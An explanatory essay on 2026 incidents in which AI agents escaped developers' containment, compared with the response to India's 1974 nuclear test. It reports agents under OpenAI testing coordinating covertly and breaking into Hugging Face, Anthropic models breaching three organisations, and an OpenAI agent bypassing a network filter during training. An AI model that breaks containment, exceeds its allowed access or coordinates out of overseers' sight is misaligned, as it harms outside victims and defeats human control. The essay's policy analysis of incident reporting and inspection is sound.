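In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI said it did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused training and most other work with its most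 capable models.

Like India's test, these incidents exposed a specific fault. Developers could not reliably contain their own systems, and in the Hugging Face case the victim knew about the attack before the company responsible did. Under a treaty that relied on developers to report incidents, the response would have started a week late, or more than three months late for the earliest Anthropic incident.

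Governments and companies responded to the attack on Hugging Face within three months. The White House accord and the US-China incident channel both came in September, whereas the nuclear suppliers took about a year to begin meeting. But the accord is voluntary, and neither government has published a definition of the incidents the channel covers or a deadline for reporting them. California and the European Union already required developers to report some serious incidents before July, so those duties were not a response to the attack.

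The nuclear suppliers of 1974 could tighten their rules while placing most of the burden on countries that wanted to buy. Stricter AI rules would burden American and Chinese developers, and the two governments that would have to write those rules want the developers to succeed. The harm was also small and mostly invisible to the public, as the *Foreign Affairs* essay argues.

The incidents could still lead to stronger rules, since the Additional Protocol came six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's nuclear programme. A response on the scale of the one that followed India's 1974 nuclear test would include a duty to tell other governments within days when a model escapes, and a right for outsiders to inspect the site. The United States and China could agree to the duty to notify through the channel they already have.
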